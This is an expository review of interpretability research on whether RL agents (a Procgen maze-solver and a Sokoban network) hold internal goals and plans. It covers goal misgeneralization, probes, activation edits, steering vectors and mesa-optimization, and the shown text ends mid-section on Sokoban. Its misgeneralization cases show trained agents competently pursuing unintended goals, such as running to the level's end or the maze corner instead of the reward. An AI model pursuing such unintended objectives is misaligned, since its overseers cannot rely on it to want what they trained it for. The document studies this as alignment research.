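# Evidence for internal goals and planning in reinforcement-learning agents trained on procedurally generated levels

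## What it takes to show that a network has a goal or a plan

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of a game board, and picks an action. Occasionally an action earns a numerical reward. Over millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network (the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions) so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. Only the training algorithm uses the reward. After training, the network acts without it, so whatever guides the agent then must be in the weights.

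For most agents, nobody knows whether the network contains a goal or a plan. A network that reliably reaches the cheese in a maze might contain something like a marked destination and a planned route, or it might equally contain many reflexes that happen to lead to the cheese. To find out, researchers have studied agents small enough to examine in detail. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a maze-solver with 3.5 million parameters, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network with 1.29 million. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

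Both agents are model-free, meaning that their designers neither gave them an explicit model of their environment nor built them around one. MuZero, for example, is different. It learns a model of its game, then runs a tree search, written by its designers, that tries out moves inside that model, so we know from its design that it plans. If a model-free agent plans, it learned to do so in training without being designed to, and we can confirm this only by examining the network.

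### Procedurally generated levels

Procedural generation creates levels by algorithm, so each new game has a different layout, with objects in different places. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and measured how much variety an agent needs in training to play new levels well. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse on the new levels than on those they had trained on, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In another experiment, the agents always met the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but when the experimenters shuffled the levels, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing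 about the game in general.

An agent trained on only one maze can store the solution as a fixed string of moves, which leaves nothing to discover about goals. Mini and colleagues instead trained their maze-solver on Procgen mazes, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban network on a collection of 900,000 generated levels. Such an agent must have learned something that applies to boards it has never seen, but this could be a good set of rules of thumb.

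Testers can also use the level generator to separate two things that always went together in training. If the cheese was always in the top-right corner, a test level can put it elsewhere, and the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner is evidence of which one it learned to pursue.

### Competent behaviour in pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the generator this way. They trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game of running and jumping, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The obstacles and enemies changed from level to level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally passing the coin by. In a maze version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agents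 later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The maze-solver of Mini and colleagues comes from the same family of experiments and sometimes shows the same fault.

Training on thousands of different levels did not prevent the failure, because the coin was at the end of every level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the mazes, varying the cheese's position more also helped, but the agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region where it could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same failure in procedurally generated grid worlds when agents are trained with standard level randomization, which aims to maximize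 average reward. Methods that aim to keep the worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) low were more robust.

An agent that runs to the coin and an agent that runs to the end of the level behave identically throughout training, so watching them in training levels cannot show which is which. A well-designed test level can, but only between goals that somebody has thought of. The CoinRun result could mean that the agent had learned to go right or that it had learned to go to the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. It went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. However, the critic, a separate output of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The two outputs therefore pointed to different goals, moving right and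 reaching the wall, neither of which was the coin.

The same researchers proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment. One is a mixture over possible reward functions R, which asks how likely the path would be for something pursuing R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The probability p_agt(τ) of a path τ comes from a mixture over agents that pursue different reward functions, each weighted by its prior probability η_agt(R). The probability p_dev(τ) comes from a corresponding mixture over "devices", which are fixed policies that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the test environment is low but p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.0674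 to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments. The test also uses only the path, so a network that only has well-chosen reflexes could be classed as an agent.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but doesn't optimize for anything; its designer did the optimizing. A trained network that runs such a search is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. A system's behavioural objective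 is the one an observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

Goal misgeneralization therefore does not prove that a network contains a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that it can occur without one and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. Their work does give researchers a reason to examine the network's internals.

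### Tools for looking inside

A neural network processes an observation in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. In the networks discussed here, the activations form a stack of grids, called channels, laid out like the game board. About halfway through the maze-solver there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. Each number's position in its channel corresponds to a place in the maze, so a researcher can sometimes print a channel as a picture and see what it tracks.

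When it is unclear what a network represents, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a chosen fact, such as the direction in which the agent will leave a square. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights w_k and computes the score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations. It predicts the answer with the highest score. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a Sokoban agent with 32 activations per square and five possible answers, so each of their smallest probes had 160 weights. They kept the probes small because a large probe can compute the answer itself from information that the network merely passes along, a danger that Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also notes. As a check, they trained further probes on the raw board.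 If those had done as well as the probes on activations, the result would have provided little evidence about the network.

A more serious limit, even after such checks, is that a probe may find information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of text of mixed tense and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from ready-made word vectors that already contained information about tense. When the simplest type of model started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%, still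 above chance.

The same worry applies to game-playing agents, although they have no ready-made word vectors. The cheese is visible in every observation of the maze, so a probe could find it even in a layer that only copies its input forward. A probe for a future move is more interesting, because the observation does not contain that move. But Taufeeque and colleagues could read this kind of information from a network far better than they could use it to change what the agent did. Their probe for the next box in play scored 74.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, yet editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's action accordingly in only 5.5% of cases on average. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what the presence of information in a network can establish.

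A failed probe is even weaker evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that it shows only that a simple linear classifier cannot read the property at the chosen point in the network. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict their agent's actions one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. They concluded that this falsified the idea that the agent plans with a numbered list of moves. That conclusion is a little strong, since the network could hold such a list in a form that a linear probe misses. The result does make the idea unattractive, though, because their much smaller probes read directions well square by square.

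To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, the experimenter has to change it. One method is activation resampling. Mini and colleagues ran the maze-solver on one maze, recorded the numbers in the channels that seemed to track the cheese, and inserted them while the network was processing a different maze. If the channels carry the cheese's location and the network relies on them, numbers from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent, while numbers from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect. The same-place comparison is essential because without it, any change that disrupted the agent's behavior would look like evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location. Resampling has the advantage of inserting numbers the network really produces, although it may combine them with others in ways that never occur in normal operation.

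Another method is a causal intervention that writes in chosen values. The simplest version adds a probe's weights w_k to the activations at a square, which pushes the network towards representing answer k there. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more exact edit. For activations h, probe weights p and a target score α, the smallest change that brings the score up to α is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

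which leaves the activations alone if the score is already high enough. The choice of α matters: too small a value has no effect, and too large a value makes the agent act at random. Even a sound edit can fail because neighbouring squares still hold the old information, so a low success rate may understate how much the network relies on what the probe reads. The opposite error is possible too. In one of the tests by Bush and colleagues, edits in random directions of similar size produced the desired detour about a third of the time, and the success of a real edit has to stand against that figure.

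A high success rate in changing an agent's actions is not a measure of planning either. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, edited several groups of channels in the Sokoban network. Edits to channels that hold only the agent's next action had the highest success rate, 99.7%, compared with 86.3% for channels that hold the future paths of boxes. Edits closer to the output change the agent's actions more easily but reveal less about how the agent chose them.

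Finally, ablation removes information instead of replacing it. In the same work, the researchers set the remembered value of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them, which erased anything the channels had carried over from earlier moves. Doing this to the 59 channels they had labelled as carrying paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To account for the different number of channels, they repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels and still found a drop of 41.3%. Ablation shows that the network needs the information in those channels but not what that information is, so the case for calling it a path depends on the other methods.

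### Definitions of planning and search

Researchers have also had to decide what they would count as a plan. In reinforcement learning the usual definition of planning requires an explicit model of the environment, which would exclude model-free agents from the start. Bush and colleagues relax it. They take plans to be sequences of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

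- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- these plans influence how it acts.

They point out that this is close to how classical AI and neuroscience use the term, where planning also means choosing actions by the outcomes they would bring. The condition on evaluation is the hardest to test. Researchers can decode a route with a probe and show that it matters by editing it, but they may not know how to detect a judgement that one route is worse than another. As evidence of evaluation, Bush and colleagues relied largely on worked examples in which the agent's decoded route changed from a poor one to a better one.

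Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan from the process that produces it. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Every agent has a plan in this sense, so the stricter test is whether the plan is causally represented. This requires a simple model m, such as a linear probe, that meets two conditions. First, given the network's current state z_t and a hypothetical later board state s_k, m must predict the action taken there with sufficient accuracy, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k). Second, changing z_t must change the agent's actions in the way that m predicts. Because m also takes s_k as input, the network does not need to store its moves as an ordered list. It can store an arrow for each square instead, since following the arrows from the agent's position gives the sequence.

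The same paper defines search as a decision process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network can have a causally represented plan without search. For instance, it might form a single route by habit and then follow it. This definition is stricter than that of Bush and colleagues, who do not say that plans must be compared by value. It is less strict than Hubinger's definition of an optimizer, which also requires an explicitly represented objective. Part of the disagreement about whether the Sokoban network searches comes from these differences in definition.

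### Retargetable search

A network might also use retargetable search, which is a search process whose goal can be replaced while the rest of the process keeps working. A car's route-finder works this way. It examines possible routes to the address the driver enters, estimates how long each would take, and returns the fastest. If the driver enters a different address, the same program can find a good route there, because only the destination needs to change. Some alignment researchers hope to give AI systems their goals by replacing the goal in such a search process.

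If every signpost in a town points to the railway station, travellers can get there from anywhere, just as they could with a route-finder. But the signposts have no single stored destination to replace, so sending people to the hospital would mean repainting all of them. Travellers may be unable to tell the signposts from a route-finder until the destination changes.

Mini and colleagues describe the goal representations of their maze-solver as retargetable because editing them often sends the agent to a different place. This claim is about the goal signal and does not by itself establish that the network performs a search. Showing that a network has a goal or a plan involves four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

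| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be the case |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is readable | A probe, or a look at a channel, recovers the goal's location on unseen levels | The network never uses the signal |
| The network uses the goal | Editing the signal sends the agent where the edited signal points | The agent heads there step by step, with no route in store |
| The network stores a plan | A probe or channel gives moves well ahead of time, and editing them changes the later moves as predicted | The route comes from rules of thumb that never compare alternatives |
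| A search produces the plan | The network holds several candidate plans, a predicted outcome for each, and a mechanism that picks the best | The standard for "best" is spread through the weights, where nobody can replace it |

Having a goal and having a plan are separate claims, and neither implies the other. An agent that always steps to whichever free square is nearest the cheese uses a goal but stores no plan. A network could also store an excellent plan for pushing boxes onto targets with no separate signal in its activations for "boxes belong on targets". Retargetable search requires both a real search and a goal signal that the search uses to judge its candidate plans.

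## The maze-solving network: where it stores the cheese location and how it can be steered

The maze-solver that Mini and colleagues examined is one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to study goal misgeneralization. The networks differ in where the cheese appeared during training, which for network n was a random position within the n × n squares at the top right of the maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the idea of provoking goal misgeneralization with a maze and a favoured location to Hubinger in 2019. Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5, because it shows this failure and is large enough to be hard to understand.

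Langosco and colleagues trained this network on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The mazes measure from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with solid wall around the smaller ones, and the agent always starts at the bottom left.

The network takes a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions, which are moving in one of the four directions or staying put. It has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so each layer can pass information only a short distance across the maze. The network has no memory, so it computes every move from the current picture alone.

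### Cheese or corner

When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent walks to it in some mazes, to the top-right corner in others, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues investigated whether features of the maze predict which of these happens. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and that had the cheese outside the region where it was placed during training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

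They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature of the maze a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the agent reaches the cheese. Three features were enough:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

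On mazes not used for fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that the agent gets the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three features removes a little over a third of the errors. All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to get the cheese when the distances are greater.

Most of the gain comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Removing that feature lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. In an earlier forum write-up, Mini and colleagues describe one maze where the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

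Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which of them prevails. The detours are evidence against a simpler account, in which the agent puts one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and prefers short walks. Such an agent would also collect nearby cheese and leave distant cheese alone, but it should be more willing to go two squares than four. The straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese also seems to matter, even after Mini and colleagues account for the number of steps, although the walls mean that this distance makes no difference to how far the agent must walk. They therefore suggest that visually close cheese activates the pursuit of cheese.

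The evidence for this last effect is thin. Step distance and straight-line distance are correlated, so their separate weights are hard to trust. The researchers describe the signs of the weights as stable, yet the weight on straight-line distance is −0.516 in the regression on three features and +0.523 in a regression on six. They also reported on the forum that, in a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance predicted nothing in some regressions. They are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of step distance.

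A commenter on the write-up by Mini and colleagues argued that a network that had learned only to go to the corner would have done badly in training. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so the agent still had to find it after reaching the corner. The network therefore had to use the cheese's position at least at close range, while farther away a general tendency to move towards the top right was good enough. Whether to call this two goals or one rule with two parts is partly a matter of wording.

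The team had expected the network to have several goals. Turner, who supervised the project, works on shard theory, the view that reinforcement learning gives an agent many goals at once, each active in situations like those in which it earned reward. Before releasing any results, he published a questionnaire under his forum name, TurnTrout. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), he asked readers for the probability that the network had a single objective and planned to achieve it. The answers ranged from 0.5% to 80%, so the outcome was not obvious to everyone beforehand.

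### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team looked for the cheese's location in the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Grietzer, a co-author, looked through the channels that responded to cheese and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he moved the cheese left, the positive patch moved left too. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly but reliably less inclined to go to the cheese, and he saw no other change in its behaviour. The team then inspected all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese in this way, though that number depends on what they judged to be tracking.

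Mini and colleagues then ran the resampling test on all 11 channels at once, inserting activations from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The 40% somewhat understates the location's influence, because two different cheese locations can require the same first step from a given square. The 11% should be close to zero if the channels carry only the cheese's location. Either they also carry some information about the walls, or combining activations from two mazes slightly disturbs the network.

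A finer-grained test gave less favorable results. For 30 mazes, the team measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares and repeated the procedure with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Other maze has its cheese in the same place | Other maze has its cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
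| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference for the cheese-tracking channels and practically none for the others, as expected. But about 70% of the change in the cheese-tracking channels occurs even when the cheese is in the same place, a weaker result than Turner expected if the hypothesis were exactly right. The authors suggest that they may have picked channels that have a large effect on behaviour generally, and point out that averaging over all squares hides large changes at a few important ones. Both explanations are reasonable, and the decision-square test does look at the squares that matter most. Still, it is more accurate to say that these channels track mainly, rather than only, the cheese's location.

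In the paper's examples, when the replacement activations come from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent goes to where the cheese was in that maze. When the cheese was far from the corner, the agent usually ignores that location and heads for the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

### Steering with a single number

If these channels carry the cheese's location, writing a different location into them should send the agent somewhere else. Mini and colleagues tested this in a very crude way. They chose a place in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55 and set that one activation to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. In many mazes the agent passed the real cheese, which was still visible, and went to the chosen place. They had tuned the value by hand on a single maze, but it worked in others too. In the forum version,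 they also overwrote the rest of the channel with a constant. The effect was much the same, except that the real cheese attracted the agent slightly less.

Few readers of the questionnaire had expected this. Turner had asked how likely it was that the team could easily send the agent to a range of destinations, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing at most 0.01% of the activations, and the answers ranged from 1% to 40%. The results don't clearly meet that standard, because the edit works much better for some destinations than for others. It easily steers the agent to places near the path from the start to the top-right corner, but when the target is far from that path, the agent often goes to the corner anyway. For the largest mazes, Turner guessed roughly, without running the statistics, that editing about 11 activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the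 time for the bottom-right.

To measure the effect systematically, Mini and colleagues use the normalized path probability. Take the shortest path from the starting square s₀ to a target square s_t, and let π(a_i | s_i) be the probability that the network gives to the correct action at step i. Then

P_path = ( π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}) )^(1/t)

which is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71. The root makes long and short paths comparable. If the same three probabilities occurred twice in a row, the product would fall to about 0.13, but the normalized value would still be 0.71.

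The normalized path probability can be high even when the agent usually takes a wrong turn at a junction, because most squares in a maze are corridors where continuing forward is the obvious move. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the agent takes 19 of them with probability 0.99 each but makes the correct turn at the one junction only 5% of the time. The agent will walk this path without error about 4% of the time, yet the normalized path probability is 0.85. The measure is therefore useful for comparing one edit with another, but not as a success rate.

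The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and aimed the agent at every free square in turn. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. At every distance from the path to the corner, the edits made the agent more likely to reach the target than the unedited network was, so the easy targets are not simply places where the agent would have gone anyway. The effect also weakens as mazes get larger, although the team's early impression was that small mazes were harder.

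The authors take the advantage of real cheese as a sign that circuits outside the 11 channels also track the cheese. This is plausible, and the improvement from one channel to eleven supports it. The edit is crude, though, which could explain some of the gap. It sets a single large value at one position in each channel, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of numbers.

Removing the cheese also makes the task easier in one respect, because the edited location then competes only with the corner. The figures 0.647 and 0.695 therefore measure how well an edit attracts the agent when there is no cheese to pursue. The examples in which the agent walks past real cheese show that an edit can outweigh it, but those are individual mazes and not an average.

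### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent without choosing any channel or location by hand. They ran the network on a maze with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v_cheese = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

Here A stands for all 32,768 activations at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels. If those activations were just two numbers, (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). For the rest of the agent's walk through that maze, they changed the activations at every step to

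A′ = A + α · v_cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square in tests on 100 mazes. The agent still found its way competently to the top right, whereas adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so subtraction did not work merely by disrupting the network.

The top-right vector comes from a pair of mazes that differ in their walls. Grietzer had noticed that the agent is drawn more strongly to the top right when an open path reaches the extreme corner of the picture. In the follow-up post *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner therefore added such a path to a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding the resulting vector as the agent moved made the agent go to the top-right corner more often, including in mazes where it normally stopped at a nearby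 dead end. Turner had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Neither vector works in reverse. Adding the cheese vector does not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector does not make it less likely to go to the corner. If the vectors changed the strength of a desire, reversing them should have the opposite effect. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why this didn't happen.

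Grietzer proposed that subtracting the cheese vector removes the evidence of cheese at one location. Adding the vector would then supply more evidence of cheese where the network already registers it, which need not change anything. The same reasoning could explain the top-right vector, which contains the difference that an open path to the corner makes. In a maze without such a path, adding the vector supplies something new, but subtracting it removes something that wasn't there. If this is right, adding the cheese vector to a maze with no cheese should attract the agent, and subtracting the top-right vector should have an effect in mazes where the path to the extreme corner is open.

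The way the vectors carry over between mazes supports this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and otherwise it usually does nothing. The top-right vector carries over more widely, with one exception. When Turner added the vector from a 3 × 3 maze to a larger maze, the agent went competently to the middle of the larger maze. The small maze has 11 squares of wall on every side, so its top-right corner is almost exactly in the middle of the picture. The vector therefore seems to mark a place in the picture where the network registers an attractive corner, because a general instruction to go to the top right would have sent the agent to the corner of the larger maze.

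### From a location to a direction

The cheese-tracking channels are halfway through the network, but the network's output is a choice of direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a July 2023 follow-up by an independent researcher, examines the last convolutional layer of the same network to find channels that matter for this choice. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responds strongly when the path leads up, and channel 73 when it leads right. Other channels seem to correspond to left, down or combinations of directions.

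These channels behave differently when the cheese is outside its training region. The researcher selected decision squares where channel 73's total activation was high. With the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, the agent went right, toward the cheese, in 98% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of cases, but this led toward the cheese in only 33% and toward the corner in the other 65%. High activation in this channel therefore predicts the agent's move about equally well in both situations, but it reliably indicates the direction of the cheese only in mazes like those from training.

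The researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares and set channel 121 to zero. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes the misgeneralization, because the researcher chose mazes in which going up is usually wrong, and weakening any upward push should help there. Setting 16 of these channels to zero in another maze changed much of the agent's behaviour, but the agent still headed for the cheese, so the signal that leads it there must be spread over many channels.

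The researcher hypothesizes that many components each add weight to an action, some in response to the cheese and some in response to the corner, and that the final layers sum these contributions. This would explain why a few features of the maze predict the outcome fairly well, and why editing one cheese-tracking channel only sometimes succeeds, since the edit adds to only one set of contributions.

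### Does an edit change the goal or the location of the cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as changing the network's goals, and in the forum write-up they call the cheese-tracking channels part of a "motivational API", or set of controls for the agent's motivation. A reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation when it could just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese, after all, should change the agent's information about the cheese's location but not its interest in cheese.

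Someone walking to a bakery will change direction if you tell them that the bakery has moved, or if you persuade them to go to the library instead. The first changes their belief about where the bakery is, and the second changes their goal. In the maze-solving network, a belief would be a record of the cheese's location that the network computes from the image, and the goal would be whatever in the rest of the network turns that record into movement towards the cheese. Editing the record should make the agent act as if real cheese were at the new location, which includes not going there if the agent tends not to go to real cheese in that place. Editing the goal should change how the agent responds to cheese whose location it has recorded correctly.

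By this standard, most of the evidence suggests that the edits change a belief. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from mazes with the cheese far from the corner, the agent usually ignored the inserted location, much as it ignores real cheese at that distance. The places that the agent is hard to steer to by editing channel 55 are also, broadly, those where real cheese attracts it less.

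In an appendix, Mini and colleagues compare subtracting the cheese vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The agent behaved identically in both conditions in several mazes, and they conclude that subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a particular location. In another maze, the two conditions led to different behaviour, and they describe "hiding the cheese" as an important approximation that does not fully explain the subtraction's effect.

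The structure of the network gives another reason to expect this result. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector yields exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, because the vector is the difference between the two. Mini and colleagues stress in their forum write-up that this arithmetic no longer holds once the agent has moved. It can still hold for individual activations, though, because each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. Cheese in the top-left corner, for example, can affect just 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect 100. If an activation's part of the picture includes the cheese but neither the agent nor its starting square, the agent's movement doesn't change that activation, and the subtraction still cancels the cheese exactly. For much of a walk through a large maze, then, subtracting the vector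 comes close to erasing the cheese from the picture.

Another commenter on the write-up drew a similar conclusion from a thought experiment. Performing the subtraction on the pixels would paint over the cheese, and the agent would act as if there were none. The subtraction should have the same effect at later layers as long as the network is still mostly decoding the picture. It would stop working at the layer where the network begins to work out its moves, so trying it at each layer would be a good experiment for finding that point.

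The team gave two replies to the question about belief and motivation. The first was that several channels encode the cheese's location, but the network appears to use them differently. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze. On this view, each channel activates a slightly different computation that leads the agent to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner replied that motivation must at some point reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network that attracts the agent to a target, which is the cheese whenever cheese is present. Under that definition, changing the cheese location encoded in the network counts as changing the motivation.

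Turner's definition is coherent and suits an agent this simple. As far as anyone has shown, the network uses the cheese's location only to decide where to go, and information whose only effect is to attract the agent acts as a destination. In that sense the 11 channels are a goal representation, since they carry what the agent is heading for and editing them changes where it goes. But the definition removes the distinction between where the agent registers the cheese and whether it pursues it, and that distinction matters for what an edit can achieve. Nobody has made this agent avoid cheese that it has located correctly, or pursue a different kind of object. All the successful edits to the cheese-tracking channels in effect move the cheese's registered location or remove it.

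The reader who raised the question thought that this would become a practical problem in more capable agents. When an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs may have no predictable effect on the kind of thing it does, whereas changing its values might. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how training produces motivations than in whether such edits could control a powerful system. One respondent to the questionnaire had anticipated the difficulty before seeing any results. When Turner asked whether it would be possible to change what the agent is trying to do without damaging its general ability to solve mazes, this respondent put the chance at about 12%, provided that the edit did more than change where the agent perceives the cheese.

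A maze with one piece of cheese cannot easily settle this question, because the agent has only the cheese and the corner to pursue. With two kinds of object in the maze, an experimenter could leave both locations correctly represented and try to change which object the agent pursues. The master's thesis summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies this kind of problem in Heist, a Procgen game with three keys and a gem. Steering similar to that of Mini and colleagues worked far less well there.

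### Finding the way without comparing routes

The agent navigates competently to the cheese or the corner in mazes it has never seen, but how it does so remains largely unknown. In the forum write-up, Mini and colleagues said they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the cheese-tracking channels. They studied what the agent heads for and did not look for a planning process.

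The mazes contain no loops, which reduces the need for planning. There is exactly one path between any two squares that doesn't double back, so once the destination is fixed, the agent only has to identify which branch at each junction leads there. That can still take a lot of computation in a large maze, but it doesn't require generating several routes and comparing their lengths.

Several readers of the questionnaire guessed how the network might do this. One thought that it might divide the maze into patches, record which of each patch's openings connect, and merge the patches into larger ones until it had computed which way led to the cheese. Another suggested that a signal spreads through the corridors from both the cheese and the agent. Both methods would suit a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring positions, and both would give the agent a correct direction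 at each junction without a stored sequence of moves. A simple bias towards the top right, combined with an ability to avoid short dead ends, would also explain some of the behaviour.

The generator also makes the mazes more regular than they look. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* points out that a quarter of the squares (those with two even coordinates) are always open and another quarter (those with two odd coordinates) are always wall, so only about half vary from maze to maze. A network could exploit this regularity in ways that would not work in other environments.

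The network has no memory, so it would have to compute any route again from the new picture after each move. Researchers could still look for a route within a single pass through the layers, for instance by probing the activations at squares ahead of the agent for the direction in which it will leave them. The known steps are that the network represents the cheese's location halfway through its layers and favors particular directions of movement near the end. The layers in between must combine the location with the layout of the walls, so a planning process, if the network has one, would have to be in those layers.

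## How the Sokoban network stores its future moves

The Sokoban network is a better place to look for a stored plan than the maze-solver, because it carries memory from one move to the next and short-sighted moves do much more harm in Sokoban than in a maze.

### Why Sokoban calls for foresight

A Sokoban board consists of walls, floor, and equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square ahead by walking into it. The player can't pull boxes, so many pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner stays there for good. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost unless that box can still reach a target.

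Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance of a corridor, while a second box and target lie at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can never reach the second one. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box out of the way and enter the corridor.

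The immediate reward favors this mistake. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step. Blocking the corridor therefore gains the agent 0.9 at once but prevents it from finishing the level and gaining the 10.

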